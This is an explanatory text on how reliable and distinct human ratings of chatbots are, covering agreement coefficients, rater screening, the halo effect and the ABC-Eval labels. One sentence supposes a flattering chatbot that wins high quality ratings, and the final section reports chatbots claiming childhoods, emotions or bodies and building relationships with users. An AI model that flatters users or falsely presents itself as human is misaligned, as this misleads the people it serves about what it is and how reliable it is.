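Cronbach's alpha measures only one part of reliability, which is whether a person's answers to several statements fit together. It doesn't measure whether two people would rate the same conversation similarly, whether a new group of people would put the chatbots in the same order, or whether a study is large enough to tell two similar chatbots apart.

A rating method can do well on one measure of reliability and badly on another. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied professional translators who marked errors in the output of machine translation systems. They compared the rankings of pairs of raters using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Raters for English to Chinese agreed less than raters for English to German when ranking the systems on a single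 document (0.29 against 0.40), but more when ranking them over all the documents both had rated (0.85 against 0.69).

### Agreement on one conversation

Krippendorff's alpha, the coefficient that Google's researchers used to check agreement on SSA labels, compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between raters who judged the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that.

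Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example with two observers, Meg and Owen, who each sort the same ten items into 0 or 1. They match on six items, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.4. Their 20 answers are fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or only 0.095, because their 60% agreement is only slightly above the 56% expected by chance.

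Ratings of 7 and 8 show less disagreement than ratings of 2 and 9, so researchers usually weight each mismatch by the squared distance between the two ratings. In a larger example of Krippendorff's, with four observers, this raises alpha from 0.743, when every mismatch counts the same, to 0.849.

Differences in strictness also lower alpha. If one reader gives four conversations 2, 4, 6 and 8 for trust and another gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1, but Dₒ is 4, Dₑ is 13.7 and alpha is only 0.71. Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Chatbot raters often do badly by that standard, and Google's raters fell far short of it on both SSA questions.

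### How averaging helps

The average of several raters' scores is more reliable than one rater's score. The Spearman–Brown formula, which earlier linked the number of statements to Cronbach's alpha, estimates the gain if k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater. If r is 0.30, the average of five raters' scores has an estimated reliability of 5 × 0.30 / (1 + 4 × 0.30), or about 0.68.

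| Number of raters averaged | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Statisticians have proved the formula only for the intraclass correlation, so the result is an approximation when the input is Krippendorff's alpha, though it can be a good one. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) collected two sets of crowd ratings of how similar the words in each of 353 pairs were, and compared the sets using alpha. Alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. No equivalent formula exists for majority votes, which many chatbot studies use.

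Only one person takes part in each chatbot conversation, so researchers can't average several participants' ratings of the same chat. They can average ratings from several people who read the chat, or participants' ratings across many conversations with the same chatbot.

### Screening and standardising raters

Ji and colleagues designed their study around this kind of average. Their procedure has four steps:

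1. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, chats with six chatbots in random order. Five are real and one is deliberately broken, and the worker doesn't know which. For each chat, the worker chooses a topic and types at least ten messages.
2. After each chat, the worker rates seven statements from 0 to 100. Only the ends of the scale have labels, "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". The statements cover whether the chatbot was interesting, fun, consistent, fluent, on topic, repetitive and obviously a machine ("robotic").
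3. The researchers run a significance test on each worker's ratings. If the worker didn't rate the broken chatbot significantly lower than the others, they discard all of that worker's data.
4. They reverse the ratings for "repetitive" and "robotic", standardise each worker's scores, average them for each chatbot and scale, and average the seven scales to get an overall score.

The broken chatbot ignores the user's message and picks a random reply from its training conversations, then replaces some of the words with words from another conversation. When one user asked whether it liked to swim, it answered, "do you live sports are u skin am in a house."

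This screening addresses the problem that made the ConvAI2 organisers discard their volunteers' ratings. Workers who give every chatbot 100 or click at random fail it. Timing wouldn't have caught these workers, since those who failed in the first run took slightly longer per chat than those who passed (7.0 minutes against 6.5). The conversations were also longer, with a median of 63 words among workers who passed, against 28 in the ConvAI2 volunteers' chats.

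Workers can pass the test by telling a working chatbot from gibberish, without thinking carefully about whether the chatbot was consistent. The screening could also remove honest workers. Four of the ten real chatbots had average scores below 34 out of 100 in the first run, and a worker who honestly rated all five of their chatbots nearly as low as the broken one would have failed.

To standardise a rating, the researchers subtract the worker's average rating and divide by the standard deviation of that worker's ratings. Suppose a strict worker gives three ratings of 10, 30 and 50. Their average is 30 and their standard deviation is 20, so the 50 becomes (50 − 30)/20 = +1. A generous worker gives 80, 85 and 90, with an average of 85 and a standard deviation of 5, so the 80 becomes (80 − 85)/5 = −1. The 50 ends up above the 80 because it was the strict worker's highest rating and the 80 was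 the generous worker's lowest.

The method assumes that the two workers differ only in how they use the scale. If the generous worker really enjoyed all three chats and the strict one didn't, standardising erases that difference. Standardising also removes the absolute level of the ratings, so the best chatbot's standardised score of 0.534 doesn't show that its average rating was only 52 out of 100.

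### What happened when they repeated the study

Ji and colleagues' first run had 249 workers and 1,525 conversations, and their second had 248 and 1,480. The share of workers who passed the screening fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. Chance would rarely produce such a drop, so the people on the site had probably changed. Smith and colleagues suspected a similar change when their own ratings varied from day to day. Low pay may have contributed to the failures. Workers got 99 cents for six conversations of about 6.7 minutes each, or roughly $1.50 an hour.

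After screening, the chatbots' scores in the two runs were very similar on most scales. The table shows the correlation between runs for each scale, with and without standardising.

| Scale | Standardised scores | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Fluent | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Interesting | 0.952 | 0.947 |
| Stays on topic | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Not repetitive | 0.936 | 0.945 |
| Fun | 0.927 | 0.919 |
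| Consistent | 0.899 | 0.880 |
| Not robotic | 0.646 | 0.783 |

Standardising made little difference, and for "robotic" the raw scores were more repeatable. The screening and the large number of conversations probably improved reliability more. Riley and colleagues only weakly recommend standardising, because in their simulations it helped most when a study had other flaws, such as a few raters doing most of the rating.

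The low figure for "robotic" may reflect how little the chatbots differed rather than careless rating. A correlation between runs depends on how large the real differences between chatbots are relative to the noise, and nearly everybody could tell that they were talking to a machine. In the second run, the scores for "robotic" covered a range of only 0.38, compared with 1.27 for staying on topic. The same statement might work well with the chatbots of 2026, some of which can pass for people.

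The same reasoning applies to the figure of 0.969. The table gives the overall scores it is based on for the five designs, each with and without a persona (an invented character).

| Chatbot | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-Encoder | 0.534 | 0.455 |
| Poly-Encoder | 0.419 | 0.344 |
| Bi-Encoder with persona | 0.318 | 0.423 |
| Key-Value Memory Network | 0.262 | 0.245 |
| Key-Value Memory Network with persona | 0.189 | 0.154 |
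| Poly-Encoder with persona | 0.173 | 0.260 |
| Sequence to Sequence | −0.087 | 0.002 |
| Sequence to Sequence with persona | −0.201 | −0.258 |
| LSTM with persona | −0.217 | −0.218 |
| LSTM | −0.243 | −0.202 |

Much of the correlation between runs comes from the gap between six chatbots with positive scores and four at or below about zero. Among the top six, the correlation drops to about 0.82. The Bi-Encoder came first both times, but the Poly-Encoder with a persona rose from sixth to fourth, and the bottom three reversed order. The correlation across all ten chatbots is also uncertain because the sample is so small. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.87 to 0.99, and the interval for "robotic" is about 0.03 to 0.91.

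Ji and colleagues also checked whether the two runs led to the same conclusions about whether one chatbot was significantly better than another. The conclusions matched 84% of the time at a 10% significance level and 82% at 5%. This is a good result, but about one conclusion in six still changed when the same team repeated the study with the same instructions on the same website. Repeating another team's study is harder. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of research on computer-written text, notes that human evaluations aren't always reproducible, partly because researchers have reported their methods poorly.

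### Personas did not help

The researchers used their method to test whether personas improve a chatbot. The version without a persona had the higher overall score for four of the five designs in the first run and for all five in the second. In a third study, they told workers to discuss a sentence from the persona. This should have favoured the chatbots that had one, but the version without a persona still scored higher for four designs.

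The size of the effect was much less stable than its direction. The persona lowered the Bi-Encoder's score by 0.22 points in the first run and 0.03 in the second. The separate scales help to explain the difference. The Bi-Encoder was much worse at staying on topic with a persona than without one in both runs (0.40 against 0.96, then 0.47 against 0.92), presumably because it kept returning to its invented character. But its score for being interesting was lower with a persona in the first run (0.40 against 0.56) and higher in the second (0.75 against 0.64). Someone who ran the study only once could have reported, with equal confidence, that personas make this chatbot less interesting or more interesting.

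### Telling similar chatbots apart

Developers usually want to compare two similar versions of a chatbot, and a rank correlation across very different systems is little help with that. Riley and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure, the stable ranking probability, which is how often every significant difference in one study appears in the same direction in a second study run the same way. They avoided ordinary rank correlations because a few easily separated systems dominate the result.

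They used this measure to compare study designs by repeatedly drawing smaller studies from nearly 140,000 ratings. The most effective change was to have the same rater judge every system's translation of a given document, which roughly doubled stability for English to German compared with assigning the work freely. The closest equivalent in a chatbot study is to have each person talk to every chatbot, as the 32 raters in the NTT study did. In Ji's study, each worker talked to five of the ten chatbots.

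The number of ratings can make a study look more sensitive than it is. In Ji's first run, the Bi-Encoder's score is based on 798 ratings, but these come from only 114 conversations, with seven ratings each. If the ratings of one conversation correlate at 0.5, the 798 ratings carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. By this estimate, the standardised overall scores of two chatbots would have to differ by about 0.2 to be significantly different at the 5% level. Only one pair of neighbours in the ranking, the sixth and seventh of the ten chatbots, differed by that much.

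One person's ratings of different conversations are also related, and many significance tests ignore this. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people all labelled for safety. They simulated two models, one that matched people's answers and one with 30% of those answers randomly changed, and tested how many ratings it took to tell the two apart. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when they accounted for it. On a set of social media comments, the number of ratings needed to tell the models apart on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when they accounted for batches of raters.

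*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports a related simulation in which the closer two models were, the more ratings it took to tell them apart. On one measure, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. Riley and colleagues instead recommend spending a fixed budget on one rating per document and as many documents as possible, but they were ranking systems by average score, with trained professionals as raters. Pandita and colleagues found that many raters per item helped mainly with measures of how well a model reproduces the full spread of human answers. A developer who wants to know which chatbot is better on average should therefore collect more conversations, but one who wants to know how far users differ needs ratings from many people.

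Estimates of how many raters are enough also depend on what counts as a stable ranking. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic voices in Indian languages, set a target rank correlation of 0.95 with the full results. Reaching it took about 200 raters for five systems but only about 100 for seven, probably because the same ranking error lowers the correlation more when there are fewer systems. Swapping two neighbouring systems lowers it to 0.96 with seven systems, which still meets the target, but to 0.90 with five, which does not.

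### When the same person changes their mind

Ji and colleagues argue that random disagreement cancels out in an average. Some of it is random, since people don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the results suggest that slight preferences are not much more consistent than coin tosses.

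Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's ratings. They argue that some ratings don't express an opinion at all, because people answer when asked even if they don't have one. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers think the second person did have relevant views, but saw the reply as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

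These examples come from 44 cases that the researchers selected because the two scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show how common such reversals are. Among all the near-identical pairs in the same data set that one person had rated, 20% had scores that differed by that much.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency doesn't simply average out. In a second data set, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, and the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the more consistent half. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because someone who gives every dangerous request 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. But if the link is real, adding more raters of the same kind would make the average more precise without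 correcting its bias. Screening raters by traits such as age, politics and personality wouldn't help much either, because these explained almost none of the inconsistency.

### When people disagree for a reason

Other disagreements recur, and we can learn about users from them. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a fixed panel of experts rated chatbot replies and agreed unanimously on only about half. Some read a brief reply as cold, while others read it as respectful of the user's privacy. On a questionnaire about attentiveness, this difference would produce a low agreement coefficient, and averaging the ratings would produce a middling score that matches neither group's view.

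Experts don't necessarily agree more than other people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a chatbot's replies on mental health from 1 to 5. On whether the chatbot kept suitable boundaries and made clear what it couldn't do, one expert's scores averaged 3.8 and another's 2.1. The stricter expert gave 332 of 360 replies (92%) a 2. The more generous expert gave 170 replies a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2. The researchers conclude that the experts were consistently applying different standards, and the pattern is far too regular to be random. But the stricter expert barely distinguished between replies, so it is hard to say what that expert's standard was.

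Standardising wouldn't fix these scores, because the stricter expert's answers on this scale vary so little that a single 4 would probably lie about four standard deviations above their average. A few unusual answers would therefore have an outsized effect on the result.

Differences in background may explain some disagreements, but the evidence is limited. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people chose between replies in emotional conversations. Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient similar to alpha, ranged from −0.02 to 0.23 across the three pairs. The pair who agreed least also differed most in background. One was a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety, and the other was a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis. With only three raters, this could easily be a coincidence.

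Researchers can test whether disagreement is more than noise by checking whether each rater consistently differs from the group in the same way. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) did this for ratings of emotional situations by splitting each person's ratings into two halves and measuring how the person differed from the consensus in each. These differences correlated at 0.66 between the halves, compared with about zero when the raters' identities were shuffled. Agreement between people was much weaker. Averages of about 3.7 raters had a reliability of 0.44, which by the Spearman–Brown formula implies only about 0.18 for a single rater. The raters had stable individual views, although part of the stability may come from habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale.

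Stable averages can hide such differences. Suppose every user gives one chatbot 5 out of 10 for attentiveness, while half give another chatbot 9 and half give it 1. Both chatbots average 5, and both would average about 5 again in a repeat study. A developer who looked only at the averages would think them equally attentive, although half of the second chatbot's users found it very inattentive.

In both Ji's study and the NTT study, each person talked to each chatbot only once. A rating of 1 could mean that the chatbot doesn't suit that user or that one conversation went badly, and the ratings can't reliably distinguish the two. If each person had two separate conversations with each chatbot, researchers could check whether the same users gave low ratings both times.

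## Whether the scales measure different things

Researchers call a scale distinct if it provides information that the other scales don't. If everyone who gave a chatbot a high mark for trust also gave it high marks for empathy and enjoyment, the three scales would in effect be one overall rating. A researcher would learn nothing from the empathy and enjoyment scales, even if each scale were perfectly reliable. This is a real concern, because the 13 scales in the NTT study mostly rose and fell together.

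### The halo effect

Ratings on different scales can correlate because of the halo effect, in which a general liking or dislike affects every specific rating. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after studying officers' ratings of soldiers. Ratings of physique correlated with ratings of intelligence (0.31), leadership (0.39) and character (0.28), and Thorndike thought the correlations in such ratings were too high and too even to be real. A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall showed the effect more directly. Male students rated the same well-written essay 6.7 out of 9 when an attached photograph showed an attractive woman as its author, and 5.9 when it showed an unattractive woman.

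An old textbook on hiring, *Procedures in employment psychology*, recommends as a remedy that the judge rate everybody on one ability, then everybody on the next. Chatbot studies usually do the reverse, with each user filling in every scale for a conversation after finishing it, while the general impression is fresh.

Correlated ratings don't prove a halo effect, because the qualities themselves may be related. A chatbot that keeps losing track of the conversation is less consistent, and probably also less trustworthy and less fun. Researchers can separate the two explanations by writing conversations in which the qualities conflict. *Autorubric* (2026) presents 100 synthetic exchanges of this kind, including replies that are factually wrong but read naturally. A judge who also marks such a reply down for naturalness is relying on an overall impression. The set tests language models as judges,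 but it would work on people too.

### Reading correlations between scales

Most studies have no such material and look only at how strongly the scales correlate. *FineD-Eval* (2022) did this for the human ratings behind the FED metric, which cover ten specific qualities and an overall score. The correlations between pairs of scales ranged from 0.38 to 0.88. The paper grouped scales that correlated at 0.75 or more, which reduced the ten qualities to six groups. The cut-off is a matter of judgment, since two scales with a correlation of 0.75 share only 56% of their variation.

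The correlations also depend on whether researchers compare conversations or whole chatbots. For *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people rated 776 conversations with seven audio models. Across conversations, overall satisfaction correlated at 0.669 with how well the model understood the user and at 0.626 with how natural it seemed. Across the seven models' average scores, satisfaction correlated at 0.949 with understanding, the lowest figure among the four specific scales. Averaging removes the variation between conversations with the same chatbot, which is where the scales differ most. Chatbot averages can therefore make scales look redundant even when users told them apart.

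Noise has the opposite effect and can make two scales look more distinct than they are. If the errors in two scales are independent, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The clearest recent evidence of a halo effect comes from *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026). The study used 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowd workers each read ten of them and rated them on 18 scales, and the researchers kept the data of 117 of the 124 workers. Trust clustered with satisfaction, intention to use the system and intention to buy. Attentiveness clustered with adaptability and the user's sense of control. Accuracy, understanding, usefulness and three other scales formed a third cluster. Müller and colleagues concluded that the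 raters had mostly reported one general impression of quality.

Five scales stood apart, including humanness and rapport, which were also the least reliable. With about five raters per conversation, the reliability of the average rating was 0.41 for humanness and 0.47 for rapport, compared with 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.64 for trust. At these reliabilities, humanness and satisfaction could not correlate above about 0.53 even if they measured the same thing. Humanness may therefore have stood apart partly because its ratings were noisy.

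The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely when one person fills in the whole form. A reader who happens to enjoy a conversation about films will rate both trust and satisfaction higher, which inflates their correlation. The raters also did not take part in the conversations, and the person asking for a film might have had better grounds for separating trust from satisfaction.

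Regression asks a more useful question, which is how much a second scale adds once the researcher has the first. Suppose two scales each correlate at a with an overall rating and at r with each other. The share of the variation in the overall rating that they account for together is:

R² = 2a² / (1 + r)

If a is 0.6, one scale alone accounts for 36% of the variance. Adding a second scale raises this to only 38% if the two scales correlate at 0.9, but to 60% if they correlate at 0.2.

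### ABC-Eval and its sixteen labels

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) used regression of this kind to compare four ways of judging open-domain chatbots. They started with six chatbots and dropped two that couldn't hold a long conversation. One of these, CEM, which was designed to be empathetic, replied "I am sure you will do great!" when a tester asked what it did for work.

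The remaining four were BlenderBot 2, Emora (the highest-scoring chatbot in Alexa Prize history), BART-FiD-RAG, which looks up documents before replying, and Blender-Decode, which writes several replies and picks the least contradictory. Forty-six students held 400 conversations with them, 100 per chatbot, with an average of about 30 messages each. The students rated each conversation on the eight scales Finch and Choi had drawn from earlier papers, and after every second conversation they said which of the two was better on each scale.

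Paid annotators who had not taken part then read the conversations and gave each one 40 labels, by four methods:

- dialogue ratings, from 1 to 5 on the eight scales for the whole conversation;
- turn ratings, on the same eight scales for every chatbot reply;
- comparisons, in which the annotator chose between two conversations on the same eight scales;
- ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation), with 16 yes-or-no labels for every chatbot reply.

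The 16 labels came from published lists of chatbot errors and desirable features. The researchers split them into eight tasks, which are the rows of this table.

| Task | Labels |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Uninterpretable: the meaning is hard to work out |
| Manners | Antisocial: insulting, hateful or very vulgar |
| Talk about itself | Preferences: states its likes, wishes or values. Life: describes its own experiences |
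| Emotion | Empathetic: responds suitably to someone's feelings. Lack of empathy: misreads them or responds badly |
| Common sense | Contradicts common knowledge |
| Facts | Uses expert or encyclopedic knowledge correctly. Gets it wrong |
| Memory | Contradicts itself. Contradicts or misremembers the user. Repeats itself needlessly |
| Flow | Ignores the user's message. Is irrelevant. Follows up on the last message. Changes the topic |

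A chatbot's score on a label is the percentage of its replies that have that label. If a chatbot ignores the user in 3 of 15 replies, it scores 20% on the label for ignoring the user.

Annotators need rules for borderline cases. If someone says that pizza is the best food and the chatbot answers, "You're crazy," annotators should not mark the reply as antisocial, because it mostly expresses an opinion. In an example of needless repetition from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023), a user says they would like to get "a dog or two" one day, and the chatbot then asks whether they would want a cat or a dog.

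The researchers learned from pilot studies that people can't watch for many things at once. In the first pilot, each annotator had three tasks with four to nine labels each, and agreement between annotators was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha. The second pilot had smaller tasks, and agreement among annotators with a graduate education rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The researchers wrote three training conversations for each task. Trainees labelled them, saw an explanation of every mistake, and could start work only if they made few mistakes on the third. Few workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk passed, and too few students took part, so all the annotators came from one company, Surge HQ.

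### Agreement and importance

A second annotator relabelled 100 of the conversations. Annotators agreed better on most of the behaviour labels than on most of the ratings and comparisons. This is expected, because deciding whether a chatbot contradicted itself takes less interpretation than rating its consistency 3 or 4 out of 5. The training probably also contributed to the difference, because it covered only the behaviour labels.

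Finch and colleagues then measured each label's importance by how well it predicted the quality of a conversation, as rated by the students who had chatted. Other people had assigned the labels, so one person's good mood couldn't raise both the label and the quality score. This was a sensible precaution against the halo effect.

Behaviour labels for emotional understanding, relevance and consistency predicted quality best, and they generally did better than the matching ratings. Breaches of common sense were also among the strongest predictors. Whether a chatbot used facts, correctly or not, did little to predict quality.

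Such results depend on which chatbots the researchers test. In Finch and Choi's earlier study of one Alexa Prize chatbot, relevance and proactivity were most clearly related to overall quality. The study could not show a link for emotional understanding or consistency, because their scores barely varied.

### Sensitivity

For each label, the researchers counted how many of the six pairs of the four chatbots differed significantly at the 5% level, using 32 conversations per chatbot. The table shows the results for the qualities that all four methods cover and for overall quality, which has no behaviour label.

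| Quality | Behaviour labels | Turn rating | Dialogue rating | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Self-contradiction 5, repetition 3, contradicting the user 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | Lack of empathy 5, empathy 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Information | Factual error 6, correct facts 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance | Ignoring the user 2, irrelevance 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall quality | | 4 | 1 | 1 |

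ABC-Eval's 16 behaviour labels separated an average of 3.3 of the six chatbot pairs, about the same as the turn ratings (3.25) and more than the dialogue ratings (2.25) or the comparisons (0.75). Most of the gain over dialogue ratings and comparisons came from judging replies one at a time, which turn ratings also do. Some labels did much better than average. Factual error separated all six pairs and self-contradiction five, while the dialogue rating of overall quality separated only one, but these results exaggerate ABC-Eval's overall advantage.

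A high count can also mean that the chatbots really differed on that behaviour. Blender-Decode was designed to avoid contradictions and BART-FiD-RAG to use facts, so large differences on these labels are no surprise. The four chatbots may still have been about equally good overall, in which case a scale that found few differences in overall quality was right.

The statistical test may also have favoured the behaviour labels. The researchers compared percentages with a z-test, which normally treats every reply as a separate observation, giving about 480 per chatbot. Related observations, like the seven ratings of each conversation in Ji's study, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

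Dialogue ratings were the quickest to collect. The median time per conversation was 2.8 minutes for all eight dialogue ratings, 4.4 for the comparisons, 19.9 for the turn ratings and 25.6 for all 16 behaviour labels. The researchers later dropped the less useful behaviour labels, which cut the time to 15.2 minutes. Holding a conversation took about 8 minutes, so collecting and rating one took about 11 minutes with dialogue ratings and 23 with the shorter set of behaviour labels. A team with a fixed budget could therefore collect about twice as many conversations with dialogue ratings, which would cut the uncertainty in each chatbot's average by about a third. The test with 32 conversations per chatbot does not account for this difference in time.

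### Distinctness

To test whether the labels measure different things, Finch and colleagues fitted one regression per method, using all of its labels except overall quality to predict the students' quality ratings. They then removed labels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal worsened the prediction least. If removing a label doesn't worsen the prediction at all, the remaining labels already provide the same information.

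They judged the loss by the adjusted R², which corrects for the fact that every extra label improves the fit a little by chance. For n conversations and p labels:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Suppose seven scales account for 30.0% of the variation in quality over 400 conversations, and six account for 29.9%. Adjusted for the number of scales, these figures become 28.75% and 28.83%, so the seventh scale isn't worth keeping.

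Together, the behaviour labels accounted for more of the variation in quality than any other method. Seven labels in particular added distinct information: lack of empathy, empathy, self-contradiction, repetition, irrelevance, ignoring the user and breaches of common sense. The turn ratings were similarly distinct. The dialogue ratings and comparisons were not very distinct, so most of the eight answers about a whole conversation added little to the others.

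This looks like a halo effect in the dialogue ratings, but the way the study assigned the work may also explain it. One annotator gave all eight dialogue ratings for a conversation in one sitting. Each of the eight turn ratings and eight groups of behaviour labels was a separate task with randomly drawn conversations, so different people usually did them, and no one's general liking for a conversation could affect all its labels. The distinct methods were the ones that followed the textbook's advice to keep judgments apart. Dialogue ratings might also become more distinct if a different person answered each question, but the researchers didn't try this. Studies that ask the user can't do it, because each conversation has only one user.

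The test also counts a label as distinct only if it helps to predict overall quality, so a scale could measure something quite separate and still fail. A trust scale could plausibly fail this way. If a flattering chatbot gets high marks for quality and only a few wary users distrust it, their distrust will barely improve the prediction, however much it matters.

### What the chatbot did and what the user felt

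Counting behaviours such as contradictions shows a developer what to fix, which a trust rating of 5.6 out of 10 doesn't. Percentages can also be interpreted without a comparison. Finch and colleagues found that 15% to 20% of the chatbots' replies broke common sense and about 10% ignored the user, so a typical conversation contained several such lapses. BlenderBot 2 used factual knowledge in about a fifth of its replies and got facts wrong in less than 1%.

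However, the labels record an outsider's view of what the chatbot did. None of the 16 covers whether the user trusted the chatbot, enjoyed the conversation or felt heard. An annotator would probably have marked many remarks by the NTT study's EmpatheticDialogues chatbot as empathetic, although users found it inattentive. The annotators in the ABC-Eval study marked about 40% of all replies as empathetic, and some of the students may have found the same replies hollow.

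The labels are linked to users' feelings, since they predict the students' ratings of overall quality. The students also rated emotional understanding and engagingness, but the researchers didn't test whether the labels predict those ratings. The study therefore doesn't show which behaviours make a user feel understood.

The researchers conclude that dialogue ratings may be the most cost-effective and robust way to measure overall quality, and that behaviour labels should supplement them for specific strengths and weaknesses. The evidence on cost supports this conclusion better than their sensitivity test does, because turn ratings separated four pairs on overall quality and dialogue ratings separated one.

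The study also covers only four chatbots and one pool of annotators. Finch and colleagues note that the chatbots may have contradicted their users at similar rates by coincidence, which would make the label for such contradictions look less sensitive than it is. Their annotators had done well on earlier labelling projects and earned about $20 an hour. Since most of the Mechanical Turk workers failed the training, a team that hires cheaper annotators may not get the same agreement.

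### Whether three qualities are enough

Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, argue for far fewer dimensions. They sort all qualities into three levels. A reply must first be understandable, then make sense in context, and only then does it matter whether it is likable, which can mean specific, empathetic or something else that suits the task. Their score follows this order:

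score = α₁U + α₂S + α₃(S × L)

U, S and L are the scores for understandability, sensibleness and likability, each from 0 to 1, and the α weights add up to 1. Because L is multiplied by S, a reply that makes no sense gets no credit for likability.

Four volunteers judged 250 replies, five for each of 50 snippets of conversation. They answered yes or no on whether each reply was understandable, made sense and had some detail, then gave it an overall mark from 0 to 3. Agreement between pairs of volunteers (Cohen's kappa) was 0.61 for sensibleness and between 0.41 and 0.46 for the rest. Sensibleness affected the overall marks most. Detail made no difference to the marks of replies that didn't make sense, and sensible replies without detail got higher marks than detailed replies that didn't make sense.

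Phy and colleagues also trained a small model for each level. The model for sensibleness, which estimates whether a reply belongs to its conversation, correlated at 0.687 with the volunteers' overall marks. Combining all three models with fitted weights raised the correlation only to 0.702, so the other two added little to the prediction of a single reply's overall quality.

This doesn't show that three dimensions are enough to describe a conversation. The volunteers answered only three questions, so their answers couldn't show whether a fourth mattered. They also judged single replies, so their ratings couldn't capture boredom or growing distrust. The third level can also be defined by any number of qualities. When the researchers replaced specificity with empathy there, the score picked different replies. Judges looked for the reply that made more sense and showed more understanding of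 the other person's feelings. They preferred the empathy version's choice in 30 of 50 cases, the specificity version's in 4, and had no preference in 16. If specificity and empathy were one dimension, the swap would have made little difference.

The two studies can be reconciled by considering how good the chatbots were. Weak chatbots talk so much nonsense that sensibleness dominates the ratings, and any questionnaire about them will seem to have one dimension. Once nearly every reply makes sense, the remaining differences lie in qualities that the earlier studies could hardly detect. This suggests that scales for empathy or attentiveness may be more distinct with the chatbots of 2026 than they were in 2020, but a study with current chatbots is needed to confirm this.

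### Counting behaviours since 2025

Several teams have adopted ABC-Eval's approach, and their results show that yes-or-no labels don't guarantee agreement. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had language specialists read 600 machine-written conversations in six languages and mark whether the chatbot showed any of eight faults adapted from ABC-Eval, such as lack of empathy or repetition. Annotators agreed in more than 89% of cases on average, but this figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, which is high when a fault is rare. The sample deliberately included many faulty conversations, which lowered chance agreement for the more common faults. German and Spanish had only one annotator each, so agreement in those languages is unknown.

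*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) had five people count inconsistent and uncollaborative behaviours in 36 conversations. A language model's counts correlated with theirs at 0.546 for inconsistent behaviour and 0.586 for uncollaborative behaviour, about as well as the people's counts correlated with one another. This agreement is moderate at best. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) sorted the turns of AI companion conversations into types, and two of the researchers agreed at a kappa of 0.66 over 600 turns. It also found that probing became less common over time. Users who rate each conversation as it ends might not notice such a slow change.

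Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, checked their counts of chatbot behaviours against users' impressions. They defined 14 behaviours that may lead people to see a chatbot as human. Some are claims the chatbot makes about itself, such as having a childhood, emotions or a body. Others are directed at the user, such as empathy, validation and talk of friendship. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots, and three other models labelled the replies.

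All four chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had similar profiles, with relationship-building the most frequent kind of behaviour. Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the opening turn in at least half of the conversations that contained them, so a test of single replies would have missed much of this behaviour. A chatbot that had shown one such behaviour was more likely to show another in its next reply. Counts of different behaviours can therefore rise and fall together even without a halo effect in the rater.

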